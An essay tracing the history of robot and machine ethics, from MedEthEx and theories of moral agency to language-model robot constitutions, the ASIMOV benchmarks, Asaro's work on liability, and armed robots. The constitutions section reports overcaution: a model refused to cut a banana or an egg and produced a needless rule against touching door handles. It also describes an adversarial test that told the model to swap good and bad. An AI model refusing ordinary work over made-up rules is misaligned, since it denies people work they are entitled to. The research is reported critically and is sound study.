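The Andersons took three duties from a standard textbook of medical ethics by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress: respect for the patient's autonomy, nonmaleficence (not causing harm) and beneficence (doing good). They left out the fourth principle, justice. For each possible action, a person scores each duty from −2 (a serious violation) to +2 (the fullest satisfaction).

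In one case a patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life, because of long-standing religious beliefs. Trying again to persuade him scores −1 for autonomy, since it questions his decision, and +2 for each of the other two duties. Accepting his refusal scores +2 for autonomy and −2 for each of the others. The ethicists say the worker should accept it. In a second case the patient refuses the same drug out of an irrational fear that began when a relative happened to die soon after taking medicine. His decision is not fully autonomous, so accepting it scores only +1 for autonomy, and the worker should try again.

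Adding up the scores, as Gips's formula does with equal weights, would favour trying again both times, by 3 to −2 and by 3 to −3, and would wrongly have the worker keep pressing the believer. MedEthEx instead learns from the ethicists' verdicts through inductive logic programming, a technique for deriving explicit rules from examples. The program compares two actions by subtracting their scores, duty by duty. It starts with a rule under which any action beats any other. It then requires minimum differences between the scores until the rule no longer favours an action the ethicists rejected, and adds alternative conditions until the rule covers every choice they endorsed.

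The Andersons expressed the learned rule as a principle that a health worker should challenge a patient's decision if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either violate nonmaleficence to any degree or severely violate beneficence. They believed nobody had stated this principle before, although it was implicit in what ethicists already thought.

They counted 18 possible cases of the dilemma, because the patient's decision is either fully autonomous or not, and accepting it can violate each of the other two duties not at all, somewhat or severely (2 × 3 × 3). They trained the program on four of these cases, and also gave it each of the four in reverse as an example of a wrong choice. In the remaining 14 cases, the program's answers matched the consensus of ethicists.

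A perfect score on 14 cases is less impressive than it sounds. Under the learned rule, the worker should accept in 11 of the 18 cases, so a program that always recommended accepting would be right 61% of the time. The test cases also came from the same small grid as the training cases. And people make most of the moral judgments before the program starts. They have to decide that a religious conviction is autonomous and a fear is not, and how bad the expected harm would be. Two doctors who disagree about a patient will probably disagree about these judgments.

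MedEthEx shows that a program can extract a short rule from expert verdicts, and that people can read the rule and dispute it. Gips had hoped for this when he argued that programming ethics would expose gaps in ethical theories. MedEthEx doesn't show that the method would work when experts disagree about a dilemma, or when a robot has to detect the dilemma itself. In 2010 the Andersons put a rule learned in a similar way into Nao, a small humanoid robot that reminded people to take their medicine and worked out when to alert a doctor if they refused.

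### When is a machine a moral agent?

A machine could follow such a rule perfectly and still be only a tool. Philosophers proposed three tests for when it would be more than a tool.

*On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), by Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders, set the least demanding conditions for moral agency. An agent had to be interactive, meaning that it and its surroundings affect each other; autonomous, meaning that it can change its state without an outside prompt; and adaptable, meaning that its experience can change the rules by which it operates. Such an agent is a moral agent if its actions can cause good or evil. It needs no feelings or free will, and Floridi and Sanders called the result a "mind-less morality". Whether something qualifies also depends on the "level of abstraction", roughly how closely the observer looks. A chess program may seem adaptable to its opponent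 but not to a programmer who can read its fixed code.

For Floridi and Sanders, people can hold an artificial agent accountable, without blaming it, by modifying, disconnecting or deleting it. Kenneth Himma, in *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, ties moral agency to accountability in the ordinary sense, the kind that applies to people. The disagreement is partly over words. Still, under Floridi and Sanders's definition, a spam filter that learns and wrongly discards a message from a hospital counts as a moral agent, which most people would find odd.

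James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, asked instead how ethics enters the machine's decisions. He distinguished four kinds of ethical agent in 2006 and explained them again a year later. In Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, they are:

- *Ethical impact agents* have good or bad effects, intended or not. Robot camel jockeys in Qatar, for example, reduce the demand for enslaved boys.
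- *Implicit ethical agents* have precautions in their design, like a cash machine that checks the balance before paying out.
- *Explicit ethical agents* process ethical information and work out what to do when principles conflict.
- *Full ethical agents* also have consciousness, intentionality and free will, as normal adults do.

Moor wanted researchers to aim for explicit agents. He thought the best way to assess one would be to ask it for its justifications, which raises the same problem as the moral Turing test. But he pointed out that competence isn't enough. Even if a robot were an excellent judge of what someone should have for dinner, that person could reasonably insist on choosing for herself.

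In *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, Sullins (2006) argued that a robot is a moral agent if it meets three conditions. It is free of anyone's direct control, its behaviour is so complex that people have to explain it by an intention to do good or harm, and people can make sense of what it does only by assuming that it has a responsibility to someone. The robot only has to appear to have the intention and the sense of responsibility. Sullins thought that a robot carer that understood its role in the health system would qualify, but that no such machine was available.

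A robot built in Bristol shows how much these tests differ. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?*, Alan Winfield describes its "consequence engine", a program that simulates the results of possible moves before the robot makes one. In his experiments, a second robot played a person about to fall into a hole. The ethical robot predicted the fall and moved to head the "person" off. When Winfield sent two "people" towards the hole at once, the robot often dithered, much as Asimov's Speedy did when he circled the selenium, and in 14 of 33 trials it saved neither.

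Winfield's robot is interactive and autonomous, but its rules stayed the same however many "people" it failed to save, so anyone who can read its program would judge that it fails Floridi and Sanders's requirement of adaptability. Winfield classed it as an explicit ethical agent on Moor's scale because it chooses by estimating consequences for others. One could argue that it is an implicit agent, like an elaborate collision alarm, because it has no competing principles to weigh. Moor allowed that the difference can be a matter of degree. The robot meets Sullins's requirement about control, but its behavior can be fully explained by saying that it simulates each move and compares the results, without crediting it with good intentions. It also holds no role that carries duties.

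If Winfield added a routine that learned how fast the wheels turn on carpet, the robot would become adaptable, so Floridi and Sanders would have to count it as a moral agent. Yet its ethics and its results on Moor's and Sullins's tests would be the same as before. Floridi and Sanders's definition is useful for tracing where harm comes from, but an engineer would learn more from Moor's.

Sullins's test has a different weakness. It depends so much on appearances that a manufacturer could help a robot pass by giving it a worried face and a habit of apologising, the trick that Bryson and her colleagues feared. Sullins was cautious, however, about the armed robots that police forces and armies would soon use. He compared them to guard dogs and placed most of the blame for what they do on their owners and operators. He thought the most important moral decision was whether to own and operate one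 at all.

### Written constitutions for robots

The kind of robot Moor wanted still looked very distant when Allen (2011) wrote in *The Future of Moral Machines* that machines capable of following moral principles seemed "as remote today as the word 'robot' is old". Roboticists had told Singer in 2009 that they couldn't use Asimov's laws because the laws were in English and nobody knew how to program them.

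Large language models removed this obstacle. A robot can now run on a model that accepts pictures and ordinary sentences, so a designer can write rules in English and put them at the start of the model's instructions. Researchers call such a list a *constitution*. Google's roboticists first wrote one by hand. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues then generated constitutions automatically and tested them against human judgement.

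They started with ordinary scenes filmed by robots and by people wearing head cameras. A model proposed a dangerous addition, such as a small child or a chainsaw, and an image generator added it to the image. The model then wrote instructions that would be harmful, harmless or helpful in that scene, along with a rule against the harmful ones. One rule forbids pointing a running chainsaw at any living being.

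The most successful merging method went through a long list of rules and kept each one only if the constitution didn't already cover it and it raised no ethical conflict. In a further process, a model amended the rules. It invented a situation in which a rule gave a bad result, rewrote the rule to deal with it, and repeated this until it ran out of counterexamples or reached a set number of rounds. For instance, Asimov's First Law might stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery, because surgery injures the patient. The amended law requires the robot to minimise harm.

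The benchmark, called ASIMOV, contains questions about such scenes, about accidents taken from American hospital records, and about moral dilemmas, some of them from science fiction. The validation set has 2,273 instructions, and people supplied 1,140 labels for which were undesirable. The score is how often the model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, agreed with those labels. Sermanet and colleagues also ran an "adversary" version, in which they told the model to swap good and bad but still obey its constitution strictly.

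| Rules given to the model | Length in characters | Normal | Adversary | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Asimov's laws after ten amendments | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| 32 generated rules, amended twice | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

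The best constitution averaged 84.3%, against 58.6% with no constitution. Most of that difference comes from the adversary version. In normal use, the longest constitution raised the score by about four percentage points, and Asimov's laws raised it by one and a half. Even these comparisons slightly favor the constitutions, because without one, the model was asked whether an instruction was undesirable, which is vaguer than asking whether it broke a rule.

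The adversary result matters more if someone hacks the robot or its model goes wrong. Specific rules then help a great deal, because a model can check whether it has left a fenced area without judging what is good or bad. But the imaginary adversary left the constitution in place and told the model to follow it, which a real attacker would be unlikely to do. Amendment improved several generated constitutions but made Asimov's laws worse.

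Some of the failures were comic. In a live video demonstration, the model objected to cutting a banana because its constitution protected fragile objects. It also refused to cut an egg because it considered the egg a living thing, though Sermanet and colleagues fairly note that people disagree on this point. Another generated rule told robots not to touch door handles without adult supervision. Because that rule would be absurd in most homes but perhaps sensible in a hospital, the researchers don't recommend any universal constitution. On this they partly agree with Peter Asaro, an early critic of general-purpose moral machines.

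Later in 2025, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues released a harder benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* It has 319 written scenarios, 287 videos and 164 images. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the most likely injury in the written scenarios 92.3% of the time on average. The best score for predicting how an action would affect the danger was 74%. GPT-5 was 40% less accurate at recognising risks in videos than in text.

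The images tested whether models could respect the limits of a particular robot body. A model might learn, for example, that each of its arms can carry 10 kg and that it must never lift anything over 20 kg, and then have to point to the objects in a picture that it may pick up. The models broke such limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the percentages are probably out of date. Jindal and colleagues also found that models did better when they had longer to reason, and that a model trained on examples of safety reasoning outperformed all the others they tested. But extra reasoning takes time, which is a problem when a robot has to act quickly, for example to catch a falling child.

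This work answers some of the early objections better than others. Moor thought the most serious objection to his project was probably that machines lack common sense, and that objection is now much weaker for written descriptions of everyday danger. Clarke correctly predicted that people would agree only on "fuzzy generalities", and one generated constitution tells the robot to avoid causing "harm, distress, or confusion". Such a vague rule is now usable because a language model can apply it to a wet floor or a hot pan, but its meaning then depends on the model's interpretation, as the banana example showed.

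Sermanet and colleagues admit that the rules in their constitutions may still conflict, and leave detecting and resolving those conflicts to future work. They also want people to review and edit every constitution before a robot uses it. That is realistic for 32 short rules, but the best-scoring constitution is about as long as a short novel, and it's hard to believe that a hospital manager would read it closely.

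The old gap between what a robot says and what it does also remains. Both benchmarks mostly test whether a model can classify a sentence, answer a question about a video or point at a picture. A robot that can explain why a hot pan is dangerous could still drop it. Google doesn't rely on good answers alone. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes separate low-level systems for physical safety, such as collision avoidance, underneath the model's reasoning.

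The method also doesn't require a constitution to forbid harm. An army could replace the rule against harming living things with its own rules of engagement. A high score for obedience wouldn't establish that a robot should follow those rules.

Safety research in 2026 also covered peaceful robots. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in AI-controlled machines, concludes that general common sense is not enough for specialised physical work. According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing working robots, Google added a further test called ASIMOV-Agentic when it released Gemini Robotics 2 on 30 July 2026. *ARC* treats the test as necessary but insufficient, because it doesn't settle what a particular robot may do in a particular place. For example, even if a robot answers every question about kitchen knives correctly, someone still has to decide whether it may carry one through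 a nursery.

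## Asaro's answer to what a robot ethic is for, 2006–2007

By 2006 some researchers were developing ethics for the people who make and use robots, while others were trying to build ethics into the robots themselves. Peter Asaro, a philosopher then at Umeå University in Sweden, thought neither group was looking at the whole problem. In *What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?* (2006), he asked what robot ethics was supposed to achieve. In eight pages he discussed robots ranging from household machines to soldiers, and he warned readers not to expect substantial solutions.

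Asaro opens with a robot that has received conflicting orders from two people. He asks whether it should obey its owner, the more powerful person, the one it likes better, or the one whose request is more ethical. People choose for themselves how to settle such conflicts, but a robot has to use whatever method its designers gave it. Even if it learns its own rules, the designers chose how it learns, and Asaro holds them responsible for how well that works. He allows that designers might one day stop being responsible for what a robot does, as parents do when a child grows up, but he expects such a robot to be very hard to build.

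### Three meanings of ethics in robotics

Asaro distinguishes three things people might mean by "ethics in robotics". One is how people should act when they act through robots, which was Veruggio's subject. Another is how robots themselves should act, and whether they could ever be moral agents, which was the subject of machine ethics. The third is how people and robots should treat each other, including whether robots should have rights.

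In the abstract, Asaro limits the ethics of relations with robots to how people treat them. In the body of the essay, he also includes the question of whether it is ethical to create robotic soldiers, police officers or nurses. One would expect that question to come under the ethics of people, since a government that buys a robot soldier intends to act through it.

The overlap is a minor problem, because Asaro thinks all three are aspects of one question: how to distribute moral responsibility when people and robots act together. He therefore wants to study robots as *socio-technical systems*, meaning machines together with the people, rules and institutions through which they act.

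Asaro wants people to look at the whole arrangement of machines, people and institutions before they decide who should answer for what. Suppose a sentry gun at a checkpoint shoots a farmer carrying a spade home at dusk because its software took the spade for a rifle. The manufacturer had tested the gun only in daylight, the commander had placed it on a road that farmers use every evening, and a ministry had decided that it was cheaper than guards. An engineer who examines only the software will find the mistake about the spade and miss the rest, while a lawyer who examines only the commander may find that he followed the manual. Some roboticists came to a view similar to Asaro's. Mudry, Degallier and Billard, in *On the influence of symbols and myths in the responsibility ascription problem*, call the ascription of responsibility a key concept for understanding the ethics of human-robot interaction.

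The idea of dividing responsibility among people works less well for the treatment of robots. When the bullies in Asimov's story order the robot Andrew to dismantle himself, they are clearly responsible. But it is unclear whether they wrong *him*, and deciding who is responsible doesn't settle that.

### Preventing harm comes first

Asaro argues that robot ethics should above all prevent robots and other autonomous technologies from doing harm, and only secondarily work out the moral status of robots or which moral theory is right. He includes harm to people, property, the environment, the robots themselves and people's feelings. His later version of *What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?*, which cites his work up to 2008, leaves out feelings. That change was sensible, because a robot nurse couldn't do its job well if it could never hurt anyone's feelings.

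This aim requires different things of different robots. A simple one only has to be safe, like any other mass-produced product. A more capable one needs control systems that prevent the obvious dangers. A robot that takes part in people's social lives should also not lie, cheat or steal, even if people don't owe it the same treatment.

Asaro also wants a robot ethic to stop people from using their machines to escape responsibility. He expected people to be strongly tempted to call robots moral agents too early, so that the robots could take the blame. *The Adventures of Picciotto Roboto*, a discussion of robots and criminal law, retells a thought experiment by Reynolds and Ishikawa (2007) about a robot with free will that robs convenience stores for batteries. Reynolds and Ishikawa conclude that "the robot ultimately chooses and carries out the crime". That is reasonable for a robot with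 free will, but a company whose ordinary delivery robot had taken some batteries would want to make the same claim to avoid blame.

In 2006 Asaro wrote of preventing people from "unjustly avoiding responsibility". In the later abstract he wrote of ensuring that they *take* responsibility, which is a stronger demand. In the sentry-gun case, perhaps nobody is avoiding responsibility, because the engineers, the commander and the ministry may each sincerely believe that the shooting was someone else's doing.

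Putting harm first makes sense for a factory arm, because people who disagree about Kant can still agree that the arm shouldn't crush anyone. The ranking is harder to apply to the robots Asaro considers most urgent, because an armed robot's job is to do harm. Either his first aim forbids all such robots, which he does not claim, or it forbids only unjustified harm. Somebody then has to decide which killings are justified, and that reopens the moral disputes he had postponed. His best solution is probably to borrow the laws of war, since states have agreed on distinction and proportionality without first agreeing on a moral theory.

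### From dice to moral agents

Asaro proposes a continuum between amoral things and moral agents, whereas people tend to assume that anything that causes events is one or the other. He notes that society already recognises positions in between. Children, for example, cannot sign contracts or buy tobacco, and adults do not hold them fully responsible for what they do.

Amoral robots are at the bottom of the continuum. They extend human action in the way that guns and cars do. A robot vacuum cleaner is one example. Ideally it would not swallow jewellery, frighten the cat or trip anyone, but Asaro notes that preventing these fairly minor harms would take a lot of sophisticated design. A self-driving car can do much more damage and needs far better sensors, yet he calls it "morally simplistic" too. If engineers design it well and it works as designed, nobody should get hurt. It has to obey traffic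 laws, which presumably don't contradict one another, so its designers need no particular moral theory. If the car carries a fugitive across a state line, or contains a part that infringes a patent, nobody would hold the car responsible. His view of the car is a little too optimistic, since a car whose brakes have failed may still have to hit someone. Asaro would reply that designers should worry first about dilemmas that arise regularly in a robot's job.

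Robots with *moral significance* come next. Their decisions matter morally, whatever method they use to make them. In the later version, Asaro imagines several dying patients and only one dose of a life-saving medicine. The hospital could draw lots, follow a principle or let a robot decide, and the choice would matter morally in each case. He also mentions automatic systems in medicine, manufacturing and aviation that override a user's command when they register it as unsafe. The designers and users of these systems recognise the implications of an override, but the systems themselves do not.

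Asaro uses a drug dispenser to show how a robot could move from moral significance to *moral intelligence*. A dispenser that serves hospital patients in the order they arrive has only moral significance. During an epidemic, when some drugs run low, the hospital might want it to compare how badly each patient needs them. Asaro says a robot has moral intelligence once people have built an ethical system into it, for instance by having it assign values to outcomes or follow principles. A robotic triage nurse, which decides whom to treat first when too many patients arrive at once, would also need moral intelligence.

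If the dispenser also revised its ranking of patients after doctors overruled it, it would have *dynamic moral intelligence*, the ability to learn new ethical lessons or even develop its own ethical system. Asaro thought the technology of 2006 could already do this in a rudimentary form.

*Full moral agency* might require consciousness, the ability to feel pain or fear death, and the ability to evaluate one's own ethical system. Full agents would have rights to life and liberty and would face justice for wrongdoing. Asaro advises against crediting robots with such agency prematurely, and against letting them acquire it before people are ready to acknowledge it. Robots might demand rights before anyone had a theory of whether they deserved them, and might not accept people's reasons for refusing.

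Moral significance is a strange kind of agency, because a pair of dice would have it. Asaro accepted this in 2006, writing that the issue at this stage was the moral weight of the choice and not the morality of the decider. In the later version he almost reversed himself, writing that morality is about the decision-maker and not the outcome. A hurricane kills people, but nobody considers it a moral agent. A robot at this stage isn't one either, but it has designers and users, who have responsibilities of their own. Flipping a coin to decide who gets a hospital's last dose could be the fairest method, or it could be callous if nobody had thought about it. The later account is better because it directs attention to the hospital that chose this method.

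The continuum also has a gap near the top. A dispenser could get better and better at ranking patients without coming any closer to feeling pain, so improving at such tasks is not enough for full moral agency. This makes the comparison with children slightly misleading, since children normally do grow into full moral agents. In the same journal issue, Sullins avoided the gap by arguing that a robot need not be a person to be a real moral agent.

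### Why Asaro starts from the law

Asaro starts with legal responsibility and puts moral theory second. He grants that legal and moral responsibility differ, but no moral theory is generally accepted, as Allen and his colleagues had already noted, while courts usually do "a pretty good job" of settling who is responsible. Engineers would therefore not have to wait for philosophers to decide what moral agency is. Asaro also expects legal requirements to be the first thing that compels engineers to build ethical robots. Finally, lawyers already have ways of dividing responsibility among many people, which a socio-technical system requires.

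Asaro's simplest case is product liability. If a company's product hurts people through poor design, substandard manufacturing or unintended side effects, a court can make the company pay damages, including punitive damages. Asaro thought this applied equally to mass-produced robots. In support, his later version cites "Robots and Responsibility from a Legal Perspective", his paper for a roboethics workshop in Rome on 14 April 2007. The verdict in the Robert Williams case fits this approach well.

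According to *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, the manufacturer is usually responsible for a malfunctioning part, and the operator shares the responsibility if he failed to maintain the machine properly. Asaro told the magazine that, for the most part, product liability applies to robots "as it always has". *Ethical Regulations on Robotics in Europe*, a 2008 survey, offers some support for his view. It found few ethical regulations that dealt explicitly with robots but a vast number that people might apply to them.

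Corporations interest Asaro because courts hold them responsible even though they are not human moral agents and, he says, often behave as "moral juggernauts". A judge can fine an oil company without first deciding whether it has a conscience. So perhaps courts could deal with robots at every point on the continuum without settling their moral status. But the comparison is limited because a robot, unlike an oil company, has no money to lose and no directors who want to avoid the loss. As *Liability for Robots* points out, a robot is insensitive to the threat of a lawsuit.

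The law of agency looks more promising. In this area of law, an agent is someone who acts on behalf of another person, the principal. According to AFCEA, an American association for military communications and electronics, the principal is liable almost everywhere in the United States for what the agent does on his behalf, even if the principal is not personally at fault. If a delivery driver hits a parked car on his round, his employer pays. By the same reasoning, a robot's owner could pay for damage the robot does while working for him. Pagallo (2011) argued similarly from a legal perspective. He found a fairly strong consensus among lawyers about agency and liability for the robots then in use, but wanted them to recognise some acts of robots as a new source of responsibility for others' behaviour.

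Ten years after the essay, Asaro was much less confident. In *The Liability Problem for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (Asaro, 2016), he called traditional approaches to liability inadequate for machines that act on their own and learn. Courts decide whether a manufacturer should have foreseen a harm by asking whether it knew of the problem, whether a reasonable person would have expected it, or whether standard industry practice would have revealed it. The answer to all three questions may be no for a machine that keeps learning after it is sold.

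Employment law has a similar problem. If a delivery driver takes the van to visit a friend and hits a car on the way, the driver is liable instead of the employer. But if a delivery robot leaves its route for reasons nobody foresaw, there is no driver to sue.

Legislators could impose *strict liability*, which makes a designated party pay for any harm, as the keeper of a tiger must. Asaro feared that this would discourage companies from making useful robots. He also asked how to tell whether a robot was tame or wild, and whether it would stay that way. A robot that was tame when bought might learn to be dangerous without its owner noticing. He concluded that people might have to rethink agency and liability altogether, but he had not yet worked out how.

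This weakens Asaro's claim that the law would make practical answers more likely, though it does not refute his 2006 essay, which offered the law as a starting point. His prediction that designers would take over the driver's responsibility has also had mixed results. In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber settled with members of her family, as Asaro's approach would suggest, but prosecutors charged the safety driver behind the wheel, not the company. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

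### From the hospital to the robot soldier

Asaro thought it more useful to ask which robots would regularly face dilemmas in their work than to invent dilemmas for them, which philosophers can always do. He named military, police and medical work, and remarked that so many television dramas are set in these fields because dilemmas are common there. He criticised Allen and his colleagues for treating moral machines as a general engineering problem. He thought engineers would build ethics into robots only when somebody needed it for a particular task.

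A hospital that programs its rationing policy into a drug dispenser enforces a particular morality through the machine, and people can challenge that policy as they would any other. But a policy also protects the people who apply it, which matters for soldiers too. A nurse who turns a patient away can say she is following the rules, which shields her from angry relatives and perhaps from her own doubts. Asaro mentions that Lewis Yablonsky, who wrote *Robopaths* (1972), feared such habits would produce an amoral and irresponsible population. Wiener had described much the same wish for protection as a motive for handing terrible decisions to machines.

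Asaro expected robot soldiers, more than robots in any of the other jobs, to bring robot ethics to public attention. Armed robots were well funded and improving quickly, and several large military projects were developing small, mobile ones with computers for tracking and targeting. The roboticist George Bekey supports the point about funding in Dabringer's collection, where he recalls that military robotics was a major source of research money and that the uses of robots increasingly disturbed him.

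Asaro also said that existing technology could make many of these weapons fully autonomous. This is plausible if he meant that they could fire without anyone's approval, which is much easier than firing at the right people.

Asaro used urban fighting to explain why that difference matters. Armies most want to replace soldiers in cities, where soldiers are in the greatest danger and nothing else can do their work. Streets, stairs and doorways are designed for people, so tanks and aircraft cannot take over. Civilians and fighters are also mixed together, and soldiers must constantly tell them apart. Soldiers have *rules of engagement*, military instructions on when they may use force, but they also rely on a great deal of unwritten knowledge. For example, a soldier knows that a man running towards him may just be late for a bus. Asaro thought a robot would lack such background knowledge (in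 the later version he adds "language and culture") and a developed moral sense. He thought designing them into a robot was difficult and unlikely.

If Asaro is right, armies will want robot soldiers most in the places where robots are worst at identifying whom to shoot. This argument is the best part of the essay, and it depends on the state of the technology rather than on any moral theory. Language models have since acquired much of the background knowledge that he thought robots would lack, though they use it better on text than on video.

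### Following orders

Asaro believed that armies already had a clear system of responsibility, in which commanders issue orders and soldiers carry them out. When soldiers commit war crimes, he wrote, high-ranking commanders usually have to answer for the crimes, and the soldiers who obeyed are not responsible because they were "following orders". He said this was why armies had tried to keep humans in the loop of their automated weapons.

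The law on superior orders is close to the opposite. Under the charter of the Nuremberg tribunal (1945), an order did not free a defendant from responsibility, although the judges could reduce his punishment. Under the Rome Statute (1998), the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, a soldier who commits a crime under orders is excused only if he had a legal duty to obey, he did not know the order was unlawful, and it was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful.

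Actual court decisions don't fit Asaro's description well either. After American soldiers massacred Vietnamese villagers at My Lai in 1968, Lieutenant William Calley told his court-martial that he had been following the orders of his captain, Ernest Medina. The court convicted Calley, and a different court-martial acquitted Medina. Asaro is partly right, because no court convicted any of the men under Calley's command. Still, he stated the rule without qualification and repeated it in the later version.

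The mistake undermines Asaro's own case. If soldiers who obey orders were not responsible, a person in the loop who fired on a commander's orders would not be responsible either. Replacing him with a robot would not reduce accountability, because the commander would answer for the robot just as he had answered for the man. Asaro could have made a stronger argument from the actual rule, under which soldiers must refuse plainly criminal orders and risk prison if they obey. An army that replaces thirty soldiers with thirty robots loses thirty people who might have refused such an order.

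### Liability on the battlefield

Asaro concluded that legal liability was probably the most useful framework for thinking about ethics in robots, and that autonomous weapons were the most demanding case. But product liability is a poor framework for that case, because it depends on a defect, and a robot soldier that kills an enemy has none. If it kills ten civilians because its commander accepted their deaths in order to hit a target, it has still worked as intended. The question is then whether the commander's decision was proportionate, which product liability cannot settle.

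Victims of a weapon can seldom sue, even when they were harmed by mistake. In July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which carried the computerised Aegis air-defence system, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Relatives of some of the victims sued the United States and companies involved in building Aegis. An American appeals court rejected their claims in 1992 because American law bars suits over combat operations in time of war. A company that makes armed robots therefore has much less reason than a maker of household robots to fear lawsuits from the people its products are most likely to hurt.

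Asaro could reply that he never meant only damages, since he also mentions culpability and criminal law, which covers war crimes. A summary on Schweitzer Online of a law professor's later book on robots connects robot soldiers with immunity in criminal law, and service robots with negligence and strict liability. Asaro could then keep his advice to begin with the law, but he would have to begin with criminal law instead of damages. Criminal courts generally need to find a person who intended the harm or recklessly ignored the risk. When a robot's behaviour surprises everyone, there may be no such person, a problem that philosophers call the responsibility gap.

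Asaro's later titles suggest that he saw a need for other tools. His 2012 article on banning autonomous lethal systems, listed in his slides (Asaro, 2017), has "human rights" in its title. *Robot Law* (Edward Elgar) includes his chapter on robotic weapons and the Martens Clause, under which principles of humanity protect people in war in cases that treaties don't cover.

### The central question or the hardest case?

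The essay does not show that killing is the central question of robot ethics. Asaro calls autonomous weapons the "most demanding scenarios" because they are ethically complex and were approaching fast. These are good reasons to study them early, but they do not show that the rest of the field depends on them. A country could settle what robot soldiers may do and still not know how its hospitals should ration drugs. A triage robot in a busy hospital might make more life-and-death decisions than an armed robot guarding a gate. Asaro also advises studying limited tasks, which is a reason not to draw lessons for robot nurses from robot soldiers.

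A stronger argument follows from Asaro's ranking of aims, though he never makes it himself. If the first purpose of robot ethics is to prevent harm, then a robot whose task is to harm is the most serious possible exception. Whether to allow that exception is therefore a central question for his robot ethic. Rationing is not central in the same way, because a triage nurse would save everyone if possible.

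Asaro's emphasis on soldiers was unusual at the time. His essay appeared in *Ethics in Robotics* (2006), an issue of the *International Review of Information Ethics* with thirteen articles on subjects that included robot dogs, Japanese comics and children's education. None has war or weapons in its title. When the essay reappeared as the first chapter of Capurro and Nagenborg's book *Ethics and Robotics* (2009), three of the other eight chapters were about war or military robots.

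### Closing questions and Plato's Guardians

Asaro leaves four questions about robot soldiers open. Can anyone build a system that makes life-and-death decisions effectively and ethically? Is it ethical for engineers, or for a society, to develop such systems? Are some of them more ethical than others, or only more effective? How will they change the moral calculations of just war theory? On the last question, the later version refers readers to his 2008 paper on robot war. He does not say which question to take first, although the order matters, because if it is wrong to develop these systems at all, nobody needs to know which of them is the most ethical.

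Asaro ends with Plato's *Republic*. In his telling, Plato began his search for justice by designing an army for an ideal city. Its soldiers, the Guardians, use their strength only to defend the city and never against its citizens, and Plato describes their education and austere lives. Asaro suggests that people looking for ethics in robots should likewise look to robot soldiers, to ensure that they are just. Perhaps more importantly, he adds, they should ensure that "our states are just in their education and employment of them".

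This is a loose reading of Plato, whose Socrates starts with a city of farmers and craftsmen and adds an army only when its citizens want luxuries. Socrates finds justice in each class doing its own work, so it does not belong to the Guardians alone. The Guardians are also a poor model for the laws of war, because Socrates compares them to well-bred dogs, which are gentle with people they know and fierce with strangers. A robot soldier could meet that standard by never firing on its own country's citizens, even if it shot civilians across the border. Asaro's remark about states is more useful than the comparison before it. Even a robot soldier that obeyed every rule of combat would do wrong if its government sent it to fight an unjust war, and no engineer could fix that by changing the robot.

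## Why killing became the main question, 2001–2012

Few people in robot ethics shared Asaro's interest in robot soldiers when he published his essay in 2006. By 2012 armed robots were a standard topic, and some in the field were demanding an international ban. Four things probably contributed, though not equally: armies began to use armed robots, militaries funded much of robotics, war suited the way philosophers work, and journalists liked the subject.

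### Counting the articles

The field's publications shifted towards war, but less than the field's reputation suggests. None of the thirteen titles in the 2006 issue of the International Review of Information Ethics mentions war, while three of the nine chapter titles in Capurro and Nagenborg's 2009 book do. Titles are a crude measure, since Asaro and Sullins both discussed armed robots in the 2006 issue. War was also only one of the eight areas in Veruggio's Roadmap and, according to Capurro, one of six issues for Ethicbots, the European project of 2005–2008. The project's members wrote of "possibly unintended" uses in war, so they may have been thinking mostly of civilian research that an army might use.

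A 2011 review in the IEEE's robotics magazine concentrated on service robots and lethal robots, and gave them roughly equal space. In 2012 Patrick Lin, Keith Abney and George Bekey published *Robot Ethics*, a collection of 22 chapters. The part on the military had three chapters, one more than the part on medicine and care.

The share of chapters or articles on war went from 0% in 2006 to 33% in 2009 and 14% in 2012. This is weak evidence for a trend, because the figures come from three publications with different editors, and without one of its chapters on war, the 2009 book's share would have been 25%. The counts support the claim that killing went from a marginal topic to a regular one, but not that it took over the field, since most of the 2012 collection is about other things. If killing was the main question by then, it was because people outside the field cared about the answer and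 some researchers thought that nobody should build robots that kill.

### Armed robots in use

Unmanned weapons existed long before 2001. In Dabringer's collection, Canning and Dabringer mention that the Austrian army used balloons to bomb Venice in 1849. The Predator, a remotely piloted aircraft, first flew over Bosnia in 1995, unarmed and used for observation. In October 2001 the United States began firing missiles from Predators in Afghanistan. Canning and Dabringer count 167 unmanned aircraft in the American forces in 2001 and over 7,000 in 2010. Most of the 7,000 were small and carried no weapons, so the total is a poor measure of how many were armed.

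According to *Military Robots and Just War Theory* (Asaro, 2010), the response was slow partly because these machines were only small technical steps beyond weapons people already accepted. Noel Sharkey gave a legal example. The unarmed Predator did not count as a weapon, and the army's lawyers had already approved its missile separately, so nobody had to approve the combination.

These steps led to something new in Pakistan, where the United States used drones to attack the Taliban although it was not at war with the country. Sending pilots or commandos would have risked their capture or death, and an open invasion would have been an act of war. Asaro argued that drones provided a politically convenient alternative. He wanted people to worry immediately about this use of drones, which did not require machines to choose their own targets.

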